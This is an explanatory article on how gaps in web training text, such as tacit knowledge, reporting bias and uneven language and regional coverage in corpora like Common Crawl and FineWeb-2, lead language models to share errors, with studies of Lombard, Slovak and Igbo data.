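# Knowledge missing from web text and the errors AI models share because of it

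## How knowledge reaches a language model and where it is lost

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in training, when it processes trillions of words and adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict them better. Most of these words come from the public web. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and filter it into a web corpus, a large collection of text that software gathers from public pages. Developers also add books, computer code and licensed archives.

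Language models can explain tax law and organic chemistry, subjects on which people have published a great deal. People have published much less about how dough should feel in the hand, how a particular factory pump sounds in the week before it fails, or what the elders of a small language community tell children about a local plant. Several research groups have tested models on such knowledge to find out how far gaps in the text explain errors in the answers. This matters in practice because models from different companies learn from much the same pages, so they may make the same errors, and checking one model's answer against another's may not reveal them.

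### From a baker's bench to a model's answer

A baker might know that rye flour from the local mill needs less water after a wet harvest, and be able to tell by touch when a dough has had enough. This knowledge has to pass through several steps before a language model can use it, and some of it is lost at each one.

The baker first has to put the knowledge into words. "Less water after a wet summer" is easy to say, but the feel of a finished dough mostly can't be described, because a phrase like "slightly tacky" helps only someone who has already handled good dough. Then somebody has to write the words down. The baker tells the apprentice about the flour, but neither of them makes a note, and much of what people explain to each other at work and in kitchens also goes unrecorded.

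If the baker does record quantities in a notebook each year, the notebook stays in a drawer. Similarly, a company may keep a detailed, well-written maintenance log but have good reasons not to publish it.

Even if the baker posts the advice online, a crawler may miss it. A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches. It cannot enter a members-only group, and it may never find a page that nobody links to. Many crawlers also skip sites whose owners refuse them. A video of the baker at work loses even more, because a transcript would record the words "until it looks like this" but nothing the video showed.

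Developers then throw away most of what the crawlers collect. Their filters remove spam, duplicates and pages in unwanted languages, and many also score pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good, such as encyclopedia articles. A three-line forum post in dialect, with half the words misspelled, scores poorly even if it contains advice that appears nowhere else.

A post that gets through is one short text among billions. Models learn a fact far more reliably when the training text repeats it in varied wording, and a long-tail fact, which appears rarely, may leave no usable trace. But thousands of recipes give a standard quantity of water for rye bread, so the model learns that quantity.

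Knowledge can also be lost at the last step, when someone asks the model a question. Researchers distinguish encoding, where a model can complete a fact in a context like the original text, from recall, where it can produce the fact when a question is worded differently or comes from another direction. A model may encode a fact but fail to recall it. For example, a customer with a gummy loaf asks why the bread is gummy without mentioning wet harvests, so the model has to connect the problem to the flour itself. If it fails, the customer gets a fluent answer about oven temperature, with no hint that anything is missing. This is an example of a blind spot, a topic on which a model is wrong or silent because it lacks knowledge and gives no sign of that lack.

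A model that can search the web while it answers avoids some of these losses because it can retrieve the forum post directly, but it still has no access to the notebook in the drawer. To measure what a model can answer from its training alone, researchers turn search off and supply no documents, which is called a closed-book test.

### What people cannot tell and what they happen not to tell

Some knowledge is lost at the first step, between knowing something and saying it, and people studied this loss long before language models existed. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began from the observation that people know some things they cannot tell. He gave cycling as an example. Cyclists stay upright by coordinating many small muscular movements, so they must in some sense know how to make them, but they usually cannot say what the movements are. They may even ride well while holding a completely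 mistaken theory of balance.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. People attend to a whole, such as the ride, while relying on the particulars that make it up, such as the movements. They know the particulars only through what these contribute to the whole, and if they shift their attention to a particular, the performance suffers. For example, a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. Nearly everyone can pick out a familiar face from millions, but hardly anyone can describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Lists of symptoms are of no use to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

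Polanyi accepted that scientists can film a cyclist and describe the movements, and that teachers can teach people to ride. But the cyclist could ride before anyone made the film, and a teacher's instructions work only because the pupil discovers, by trying, what the words leave out. This matters for training on text because the web's plentiful advice on learning to ride a bicycle is written for readers who can get on one and practise, which a language model can't do.

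Polanyi's phrase covers knowledge that people cannot put into words. Tacit knowledge now usually also includes knowledge that people use but have not put into words. Much of this broadening is due to the sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separated three kinds of tacit knowledge that earlier writing had treated as one.

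Relational tacit knowledge is what people happen not to say. They may be guarding a secret, or it may not occur to them that the other person needs to hear it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason" and adds that much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind. The baker's remark about wet harvests is another example, since the baker would make it to anyone who asked.

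Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle or how dough should feel. Collins holds that science can in principle describe it, although a written account of balance does not enable anyone to ride.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic draws on it, because the rider has to know what local drivers expect. Baking also draws on it. Collins grants that machines can do much of a master baker's work, but not that they can judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He holds that nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

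The three kinds usually occur together in one activity and feel alike to a learner, but they present different problems for someone assembling training text. An interviewer can collect relational knowledge by asking the right questions, while somatic knowledge requires measurement or practice. Collective knowledge is harder to classify, because a community that cannot list what it knows still leaves traces of it in how its members talk, and models process a great deal of talk. Grammar is the clearest case, since most texts follow its rules without stating them, and models follow them too. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues on related grounds that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, where a rule that nobody wrote into a system corresponds to an internal structure that guides its behavior. Davies's definition is much less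 demanding than Polanyi's and involves no skilled performer, but it does make clear that models can learn things from people's text that people never stated.

### Reporting bias

Unlike the knowledge Polanyi described, some knowledge is easy to state but rarely written down because everybody already knows it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between how often people write about things and how often those things occur.

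Knext, a program for building up general knowledge from text, turned sentences into simple claims and counted them, on the reasonable assumption that a claim which appears more often is more likely to be true. This sometimes works. Knext extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the reverse claim 126 times. But it also extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

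People usually want to tell listeners something they don't already know. The philosopher Paul Grice made it a maxim of conversation to be as informative as necessary, and no more. Speakers therefore leave out what both sides take for granted and mention what is unusual. They say "a man with one leg" but hardly ever "a man with two legs". They also favor what interests them or matters to them, whether or not it is common, so people reporting on a forest fire count the houses and leave out the chipmunks. A program that treats frequency in text as frequency in the world will therefore produce a very distorted picture of the world. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, Gordon and Van Durme found the word "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

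For road and air accidents, they could compare the text with official statistics. The last column below shows how many mentions they counted per crash.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

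The ratios are rough because the mentions span different years and countries, but a plane crash gets roughly 18,000 times the attention of a car crash. A reader who judged danger by counting mentions would wrongly conclude that flying is more dangerous than driving.

Gordon and Van Durme also noticed that text can convey obvious facts indirectly. A person who complains that both legs hurt implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses normally break. Early tests of whether language models pick up this indirect evidence were not encouraging. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time estimated the likelihood of common but unmentioned events better than raw counts would suggest, but overestimated the likelihood of very rare events even more than their training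 text did.

Color gave a cleaner test. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked paid online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colors. They compared the answers with the color words directly before each object's name in Google's collection of scanned books, and with the colors that language models filled in after phrases such as "Most bananas are". In the books, "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers named a color about 6% of the time for objects with one typical color, and about 20% of the time for objects such as shirts and cars, which come in any color. For the single-color objects, the most frequent color word in the books matched the workers' choice in 44% of cases, and the best language model's answer matched it in 43%. Models trained on pictures as well as text did better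 but still had the same problem.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) got different results when they tested much larger models on the same objects, with five worked examples in each prompt (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*). The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 named the typical color of 82% of the single-color objects, and Google's largest PaLM model 81%. Of ten PaLM errors they discuss, only one was a plain mistake (a red picnic basket). As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgment, while their agreement with the word counts levelled off or fell.

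Liu and colleagues could not say for certain how the models learned these colors. The scanned books were not the models' training text, and a count of neighboring words misses any longer passage that explains what color a thing is. This raises more doubt about the count than about the models. A fact can look nearly absent from a corpus under one search method and still be there, spread over sentences the search did not cover.

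Larger models and more training data have not helped everywhere. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions that models use to learn to connect pictures with words. People who caption a photograph seldom say how many things are in it, where those things are relative to each other, what is missing from the scene or what happened before and after. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, Kamath and colleagues estimated that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a temporal relation and 1.7% a count. They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an image-matching model trained on LAION, that varied in model size and amount of data. Increasing scale did not improve performance on spatial or temporal relations and improved it very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching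 human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. A version trained partly on captions translated from other languages did no better overall, which suggests that speakers of different languages leave out the same things.

Kamath and colleagues think color is the easier case because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have nothing visible in common. Captions are also short, so they probably contain fewer indirect clues to unstated facts than ordinary prose does.

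Annotators mention things that captions usually omit far more often when the instructions ask for them. Kamath and colleagues gave the same 100 photographs to groups of annotators under different instructions. With the wording of an older captioning project, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% a relation in time. When the instructions asked for these things, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. One open model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after additional training on data in which counting was as common as in the captions written under the new instructions. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The gain is real but small, and people score 100%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the best commercial ones already handled spatial relations almost perfectly. Their developers do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether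 scale or deliberate collection made the difference.

### Everyday knowledge at the end of 2026

By late 2026 the plain versions of these tests were no longer hard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulties that remained. Researchers at Google published the exam in November, with 544 questions that people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, a seed question and three close variants.

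The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

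These figures are somewhat harsher than a random sample of easy questions would give, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Only 16 of the 544 questions fall under common sense and physical reasoning, and most of the rest test skills such as counting, reading and following instructions. Given four tries, the top five models succeeded on every family. A model that solves a task on one try and fails it on the next is unreliable, which is a problem for anyone who depends on it, but it does not necessarily lack knowledge, and more text about everyday objects would not obviously make it more reliable.

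Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it because of how the question is worded. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a question that several well-known models got wrong. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to drive or walk. The models recommended walking because the distance is so short, overlooking that the car has to be at the car wash. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests with a similar flaw, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, pointed out the flaw and declined to go ahead in 55% of cases. Eight of the 12 did so in fewer than 30%.

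Wu and colleagues then returned to answers in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request. They asked four of the models about the underlying fact directly, without the story and the numbers, and each gave a sound answer in more than 90% of those cases. This figure excludes answers in which a model never noticed the problem, which made up between 29% and 60% of the total depending on the model. For those, the experiment cannot distinguish whether the model lacked the knowledge or was distracted. The failure rates also don't describe ordinary use, since Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a strong model fail. Still, missing text does not explain a good share of these errors.

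### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of such failures tend to confuse three claims: that the corpus lacks some piece of knowledge, that a model lacks it, and that models all make the same errors because the text they share lacks it. Each claim can sound like a consequence of the one before, but none follows automatically, so each needs its own evidence.

Showing that knowledge is absent from a corpus requires searching it, but a search can return false matches or miss relevant text. Kamath and colleagues point out that a search for "right of" also finds "right of way", so they read a sample of 100 hits for each kind of caption before making any estimates. The color counts probably missed relevant text. Outside researchers can't search the training text of most frontier models because the developers don't release it. They rely on public corpora instead, so they can only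 conclude that the knowledge is likely to be missing.

A tester can show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge only by asking for it several times, in different words and without a distracting story, and never getting the right answer. Scarcity in text is not enough evidence, because the large models of 2022 correctly named the colors of objects whose colors people seldom mention. A model can also fail to learn or recall what its training text plainly contained, so a gap in its knowledge does not show that the information was scarce.

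The claim about all models needs the most evidence. It requires answers to the same questions from models by different developers, and a record of which wrong answers they gave, since two models can fail the same question in different ways. It also requires evidence that the shared errors are concentrated where the text is thin, and a reason to rule out other causes. One such cause may be at work in the study by Wu and colleagues, where the models, especially the weaker open ones, failed on overlapping sets of requests, although several could state the relevant fact when asked directly. A shared tendency to start calculating as soon as numbers appear would produce that overlap even if the corpus had no gap. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to compare questions the corpus covers poorly with equally difficult questions it covers well.

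## Which languages and regions a public web corpus covers

Two of the largest public web corpora are FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, which covers more than a thousand other languages. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, led the work on both. The two corpora are built from Common Crawl, so their makers faced many of the same choices as commercial developers who start with that data.

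### From Common Crawl to FineWeb

Common Crawl publishes a new archive of pages about once a month. It describes each archive as a sample of the web, but the sample is very uneven. In its 2026 statistics, 0.61% of pages have addresses with African endings and 29.70% have addresses with European endings. Both continents supply more pages than these figures show, because 44.95% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which don't indicate a country. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always favored English and has asked speakers of other languages for help.

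FineWeb-2 has a separate corpus for each language and sorts pages with a program called GlotLID. GlotLID identifies the most likely language of each page and gives a confidence score, and FineWeb-2 keeps the page only if the score reaches the threshold for that language. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) gives the threshold for Slovak as 0.667. A small language may lose pages written in dialect or with improvised spelling, because they score below the threshold or GlotLID mistakes them for a larger neighboring language.

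Mistakes in the other direction fill a small language's corpus with text in other languages. Suppose that for every page in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, the web holds a thousand pages in Italian. If the program recognizes every Lombard page but mistakes one Italian page in a thousand for Lombard, half of the Lombard corpus will be Italian. The same error would barely change the Italian corpus.

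The FineWeb-2 paper acknowledges that GlotLID confuses closely related languages and that it was not possible to test each language individually. FineWeb-2 adds a filter that looks for characteristic words, but only for languages with more than 10% measured contamination. Outside checks are also limited. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set for measuring language-identification errors on web text, covers 109 languages, about a tenth of the number in FineWeb-2.

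Typical quality filters reject a page that has too many repeated lines, too many symbols or too few common words such as "the" and "of". Rules written for English work badly on other languages. Thai and Khmer, for example, have no spaces between words, so a limit on average word length would reject ordinary pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) presents a pipeline that adapts its processing to each language, which avoids the crudest of these errors. But setting a sensible limit requires examples of ordinary text in the language, and the smallest languages may have little beyond Wikipedia and a Bible translation.

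Software also removes near-copies. It converts the short word sequences in each document into numbers, keeps a small set of those numbers as a fingerprint, and discards all but one of the documents whose fingerprints largely match. This prevents a model from training on the same news agency story hundreds of times. But it can also remove original text, because short pages built on one template, such as online dictionary entries, may look like copies of each other. Losing these entries matters more for a small language, which may have only one online dictionary, than for English, which has many.

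### Page shares and numbers of speakers

Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages in each language. It says it identifies languages with a detector called CLD2, which can recognize 160 of them, and counts each page under its main language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares for the March 2026 crawl alongside numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers. It does not include Hindi, so the Hindi row below combines a page share from *Chitrakshara* (2026), a paper on data for Indian languages, with a speaker number from *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026). The last column divides each language's page share by its number of speakers, scaled so that English is 100.

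| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 100 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 420 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 375 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 6 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 2 |
| Hindi | 600 | 0.2% (older crawl) | 1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.8 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.5 |

Icelandic and Tamil have almost the same share of the crawl, although Tamil has more than 200 times as many speakers. A language with many speakers can still have little text in the crawl if they write online in another language. Burkert and colleagues explain Tagalog's share this way, since English dominates the Philippine web.

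Swahili also has many speakers but little web text. Estimates range from about 60 million to over 200 million speakers, most of whom learned it as a second language. *FineWeb2* lists 1.2 million Swahili documents with 570 million words. It lists 10.2 million documents with 6.6 billion words for Estonian, which has about 1.1 million speakers.

Popular essays often quote older language shares that are still roughly right. Dennison (2025), in *What AI doesn’t know*, a reprint of Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge*, put English at 44% of Common Crawl, Hindi at 0.2% and Tamil at 0.04%. English fell to 41.06% in March 2026 and, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), to 40.58% in July. Tamil's share is now slightly higher than in the essay. *Chitrakshara* agrees with the essay on Hindi but puts English at about 46%, which suggests that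 its numbers are even older.

These are shares of what Common Crawl collected, and other ways of counting give different results. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* also cites W3Techs, a survey of websites, which put English at about 49.6% of sites in the same month. Counting sites by language is complicated because many publish in more than one. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, a research group that studies languages online, estimates that 15% of websites do, with an average of five languages each. Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts several languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

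The shares are rough, but they predict how well models handle a language. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's page share, so a tenfold increase in share went with roughly the same gain in quality each time. Page counts are unlikely to be the only cause, since developers also put more work into languages with a large web presence, and the gap between large and small languages is narrowing as new models come out. The test is also weak evidence of local knowledge, because a model can translate a sentence into Tamil without knowing anything about Tamil Nadu.

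### Sorting 30.9 billion documents by region

FineWeb and FineWeb-2 record a page's language but not its country, so a researcher can't look up how much of the English comes from Jamaica or how much of the Arabic comes from Morocco. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to add the country to all 30.9 billion documents in the two corpora, using only their web addresses. The clues include country endings such as .fr and paths such as "/uk/" on an international company's site. They also built a table of 1.3 million address patterns by comparing addresses with page language settings in older Common Crawl records.

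The method assigned a region to 25.6% of the documents. English was the main difficulty. An earlier version of the analysis, which included all of FineWeb-2 but only about one in 50 of the English documents, placed 54.6% of its 5.5 billion documents. The other 25.4 billion documents are all English, and the method placed only about a fifth of them. English makes up more than four fifths of the combined corpus. If a Nigerian, an Indian and an American all write in English on .com sites, the web addresses may not show where each writer is from.

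The regions it did assign are uncertain too. Al Ghussin and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so they compared samples of their labels with the page's declared locale and the server's location. High-confidence labels agreed with the declared locale 41.4% of the time and with the server's location 21.9% of the time. For low-confidence labels, the figures were 9.6% and 17.1%. Some disagreement is harmless, since a bakery in Cairo may rent a server in France. But the labels can't show where an author lives or whom a page is for, and Al Ghussin and colleagues advise against using them that way.

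They then looked at what the documents are about. They grouped the documents into locales, each a combination of a language and a region, such as Arabic in Egypt, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from every locale that had enough text. That left 5,954 locales in 297 languages. For each locale, software sorted the sample into topics by similarity of content and compared each topic with descriptions of 14 cultural categories, including knowledge, norms and morals, artifacts, dialects and relationships. A language model reviewed nearly all the matches.

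Al Ghussin and colleagues paired 14 categories with 19 world regions and counted a pairing as covered if at least 50 documents supported it. All 266 pairings passed, so the corpus has no complete gaps at this level of detail. The amount of text, however, differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. A model trained on the corpus will have processed some text about values in Central Asia and artifacts in Middle Africa, but far less than about the same topics in Europe.

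A model cannot learn knowledge that is absent from the corpus, however much its training improves. If the knowledge is present but rare, a larger model, repeated training on the rare pages or a search tool might be enough.

However, the test is very easy to pass. Fifty documents about "knowledge" in all of Middle Africa could leave out nearly everything people there know. The method also divides each topic among all 14 categories instead of choosing one. On average, the best-matching category received 12.4% of the weight, compared with 7.1% under an even division. A region with millions of documents will therefore exceed 50 in every category almost regardless of what they are about.

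The category labels are also unreliable. Two people who independently labeled 100 topics often disagreed, and eventually agreed on a category for 85 of them. The final automatic label matched theirs for 22.4% of those 85. To check whether such errors could have produced their result, Al Ghussin and colleagues randomly reassigned topics at the observed error rate, a thousand times under each of several conditions. All 266 pairings stayed covered every time. The count therefore doesn't depend on particular labels, but it also carries little information about which subjects the text covers.

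Coverage looks worse for single locales, where 9.6% of locale-category pairs had fewer than 50 documents. The figure rose to 51.5% when Al Ghussin and colleagues assigned each topic entirely to one category. Whether a gap appears depends heavily on how topics are assigned to categories, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how much is really missing. The gap is clearer for Chichewa in Malawi, which has only 546 documents in total and fewer than 50 in each of the 14 categories.

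English text also makes some of the gaps between regions harder to see. In the earlier version, which had only a small sample of English, several regions appeared to lack text, and the Caribbean lacked it in every category. The full corpus contains 66.5 million English documents from the Caribbean but only 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. For Middle Africa, the figures are 20.5 million and 1.6 million. English is an official language in many Caribbean countries, so much of the Caribbean text may well be local. Other pages may come from hotel chains and travel sites, or from foreign sites that use a local domain ending because it is cheap or memorable. Al Ghussin and colleagues ignore the endings best known for this, such as .tv and .ai, but foreign text under any ending they missed would be counted under the wrong region.

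Text from one country is also a poor substitute for text from another that shares its language. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of categories between locales on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Arabic from Egypt and Morocco differed by 0.079, and English from India and the United States by 0.071. These differences are small, but far larger than random splits produced. When the researchers randomly divided a single locale's documents in two, the halves differed by less than 0.002 in 95% of trials.

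They also classified 277 published benchmarks on cultural subjects, using the same categories, to see where tests of models exist. Of the 266 pairings of locale and category, 56 had text in the corpus but no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked a benchmark in 11 of the 14 categories and Central America in 10. Even British English, the largest locale with 1.33 billion documents, lacked one in eight. For these pairings, researchers have no published results that could show whether models learned what the text contains.

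### What the counted documents contain

All of these figures count documents regardless of what they contain. The only reliable way to check the contents is to have someone who knows the language read a sample. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, did this for Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers and no agreed spelling. (The title is a Lombard proverb meaning "whoever is born from a log smells of wood", which they offer as a local version of "garbage in, garbage out".) A native speaker read 100 random examples from each of several corpora and judged whether they were usable.

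The largest corpus, NLLB, is supposed to contain more than 8.7 million pairs of matching Lombard and English sentences, but only one pair in the sample of 100 was usable. In CulturaX, a web corpus in 167 languages, 7% of the Lombard text was usable. The rest was boilerplate, nearly all of it stub articles about towns and railway stations that bots had written for Wikipedia. In HPLT 3.0, another web corpus, 12% was usable, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. These are the identification errors described above, and they are common enough to make the corpus useless to anyone who can't sort it by hand.

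Signoroni and Rychlý conclude that web-scraped corpora for languages like Lombard consist almost entirely of noise, misidentified languages and boilerplate, though their own results are a little more mixed. In Glot500, a third web corpus, 45% of the sample was usable, as was 88% of a set of 346 Lombard and Italian sentence pairs from Wikimedia projects. They did not audit FineWeb-2, so its Lombard portion may be better or worse. Their samples do show that the size of a corpus is a poor guide to how much usable text it contains. Going by the sample percentages, the 1.6 million Lombard entries in HPLT include about 190,000 usable ones, while the 340,000 in Glot500 include about 150,000.

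Lombard has western and eastern varieties with different spellings, and Signoroni and Rychlý found that almost all of the real text follows western conventions. In CulturaX, 98% of the Lombard is in eastern spelling, but that is the corpus made up of bot-written stubs. An eastern Lombard speaker from Brescia or Bergamo might see Lombard on a model's list of supported languages even though the training text contained almost nothing in their variety.

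Lombard is an extreme case. Slovak, with five million speakers and a standard spelling, does much better. Šuppa and colleagues gave a language model tools to search and count the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb-2 and had it look for systematic defects. A native speaker then labeled samples without knowing which ones the model had flagged. In a random sample of 25 documents, two (8%) were defective, meaning junk or not properly Slovak.

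The largest defect in the Slovak corpus was a content farm, a network of sites full of machine-generated pages. It accounted for 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the corpus, and for 12.3% of the words because its pages were long. In one crawl from early 2023, it made up 38.7% of the Slovak pages. Filters for garbled or repetitive text don't easily catch such pages, and 86.6% of the farm's pages would have passed even stricter thresholds. Confusion with Czech was a much smaller problem. Czech documents labeled as Slovak made up 0.12% of the corpus, and documents mixing the two languages made up 0.17%.

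Even good text can be counted more than once, because web corpora overlap. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a language model built mainly for Tamil, compared the web corpora that supplied the model's training text. It found that 58% of the Tamil in the C4 corpus had a near-copy in another corpus, CulturaX. A sentence-level check of a third corpus, CC-100, showed that 79% of its text was already in the larger collections. A developer who added up the sizes of all the available Tamil corpora would therefore greatly overestimate how much Tamil there is to learn from.

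A locale can also have many documents but few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that in 34% of their locales, a single website supplied more than half of the documents they sampled. In 83 locales, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a farm of machine-translated pages. Thousands of pages translated from English would count as coverage of the local language and region, but they might contain no local knowledge that English speakers lack.

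Counting pages by language can also miss knowledge that a corpus contains, because people write about their own communities in other languages. A search of the Haitian Creole pages in FineWeb-2 would not find what Haitians have written in French or English about their festivals and cooking, although a model could learn it from the French and English pages.

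## Igbo culture tested in English and in Igbo

When a model wrongly answers a question in Igbo about an Igbo custom, it may have misinterpreted the question, or it may lack information about the custom. A test given only in Igbo can't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. Practice in Igbo would help with misinterpretation but wouldn't supply missing information about the custom.

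About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo, and people also write about Igbo life in English, Nigeria's official language. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues therefore asked models the same questions in both languages. If a model succeeds in English but fails in Igbo, the language is the obstacle, while a model that fails in both probably lacks the knowledge or can't recall it.

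### A test built from Igbo sources

The test, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions in six domains: food (73), religion and festivals (67), kinship (58), proverbs and other oral traditions (38), etiquette (35) and funerals (25). Native speakers from two Igbo-speaking states, Imo and Ebonyi, created the material from community sources, without copying from the web. A linguist checked every line of Igbo. Native speakers then reviewed each item for accuracy and cultural fit, and the team revised or removed items on which the reviewers disagreed. The questions are unlikely to be in models' training data, though some of the better-known proverbs may well be.

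Most questions ask for reasons, such as why a family might bury a child without mourning rites. The answer to that one depends on the belief in *ogbanje*, children thought to die young and return to the same mother again and again.

Each question comes in two formats. The multiple-choice version has one correct option and three wrong ones, each written to catch a particular misunderstanding. A wrong option may reflect Western customs, substitute a practice of the Yoruba or Hausa (two other large Nigerian peoples), repeat a stereotype about Africa in general, or describe only the surface of a custom. The open-ended version requires an explanation in two to four sentences.

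Uzor and colleagues tested eight models: three Llama models from Meta, GPT-4o mini and two open GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and AfriqueQwen 14B, which its developers had trained further on African languages. The models answered under three conditions: entirely in English, entirely in Igbo, and with an English instruction and an Igbo question.

One linguist, a native Igbo speaker, scored all 1,415 open-ended answers to 59 of the questions without knowing which model had written them. Each answer received 0 to 2 points for each of cultural accuracy, depth, language quality and fit to the situation. For accuracy, 2 meant completely correct and specific to Igbo culture, 1 meant partly correct or superficial, and 0 meant wrong, invented or blank.

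### One proverb in both formats

One question is about the proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke". The *obi* is the main house of the head of a family compound, and the *mkpuke* is the house of one wife and her children. The proverb means that people share resources first across the extended family and then within the nuclear family.

One of the wrong options explains the proverb as a rule that resources "must be strictly divided into equal individual portions", disregarding family hierarchies, for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject this without having seen the proverb before, because the wording is extreme and fits badly with a saying about family. If the other wrong options are equally easy to reject, the model can find the right one by elimination. The open-ended version has no options to eliminate, so the model has to supply what the two houses stand for and which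 comes first. A well-written paragraph on generosity would miss the point.

Uzor and colleagues do not print any model's explanation of this proverb. They report that AfriqueQwen invented social labels and gave rituals the wrong meaning, and that GPT-4o mini based its explanations on Western assumptions. The six answers they print, all to questions in Igbo, became repetitive, and the linguist labeled them all as breakdowns. One consists of the word "Onye" followed by "agha" 166 times. Such an answer shows that the model could not write Igbo under these conditions, but not whether it knew the custom.

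### Fluent answers, few of them correct

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in the all-English and all-Igbo conditions, and the linguist's average scores for open-ended answers in all three conditions. It leaves out GPT-OSS 20B because 60.5% of its multiple-choice responses were empty. The model's reasoning used up the permitted length before it could answer.

| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Cultural accuracy (0–2) | Language quality (0–2) |
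|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

In English, every model in the table chose the right option at least 96% of the time. But the linguist judged 93% of the English explanations to be mainly invented and only 4% to be correct. On the same 59 questions, across all three conditions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

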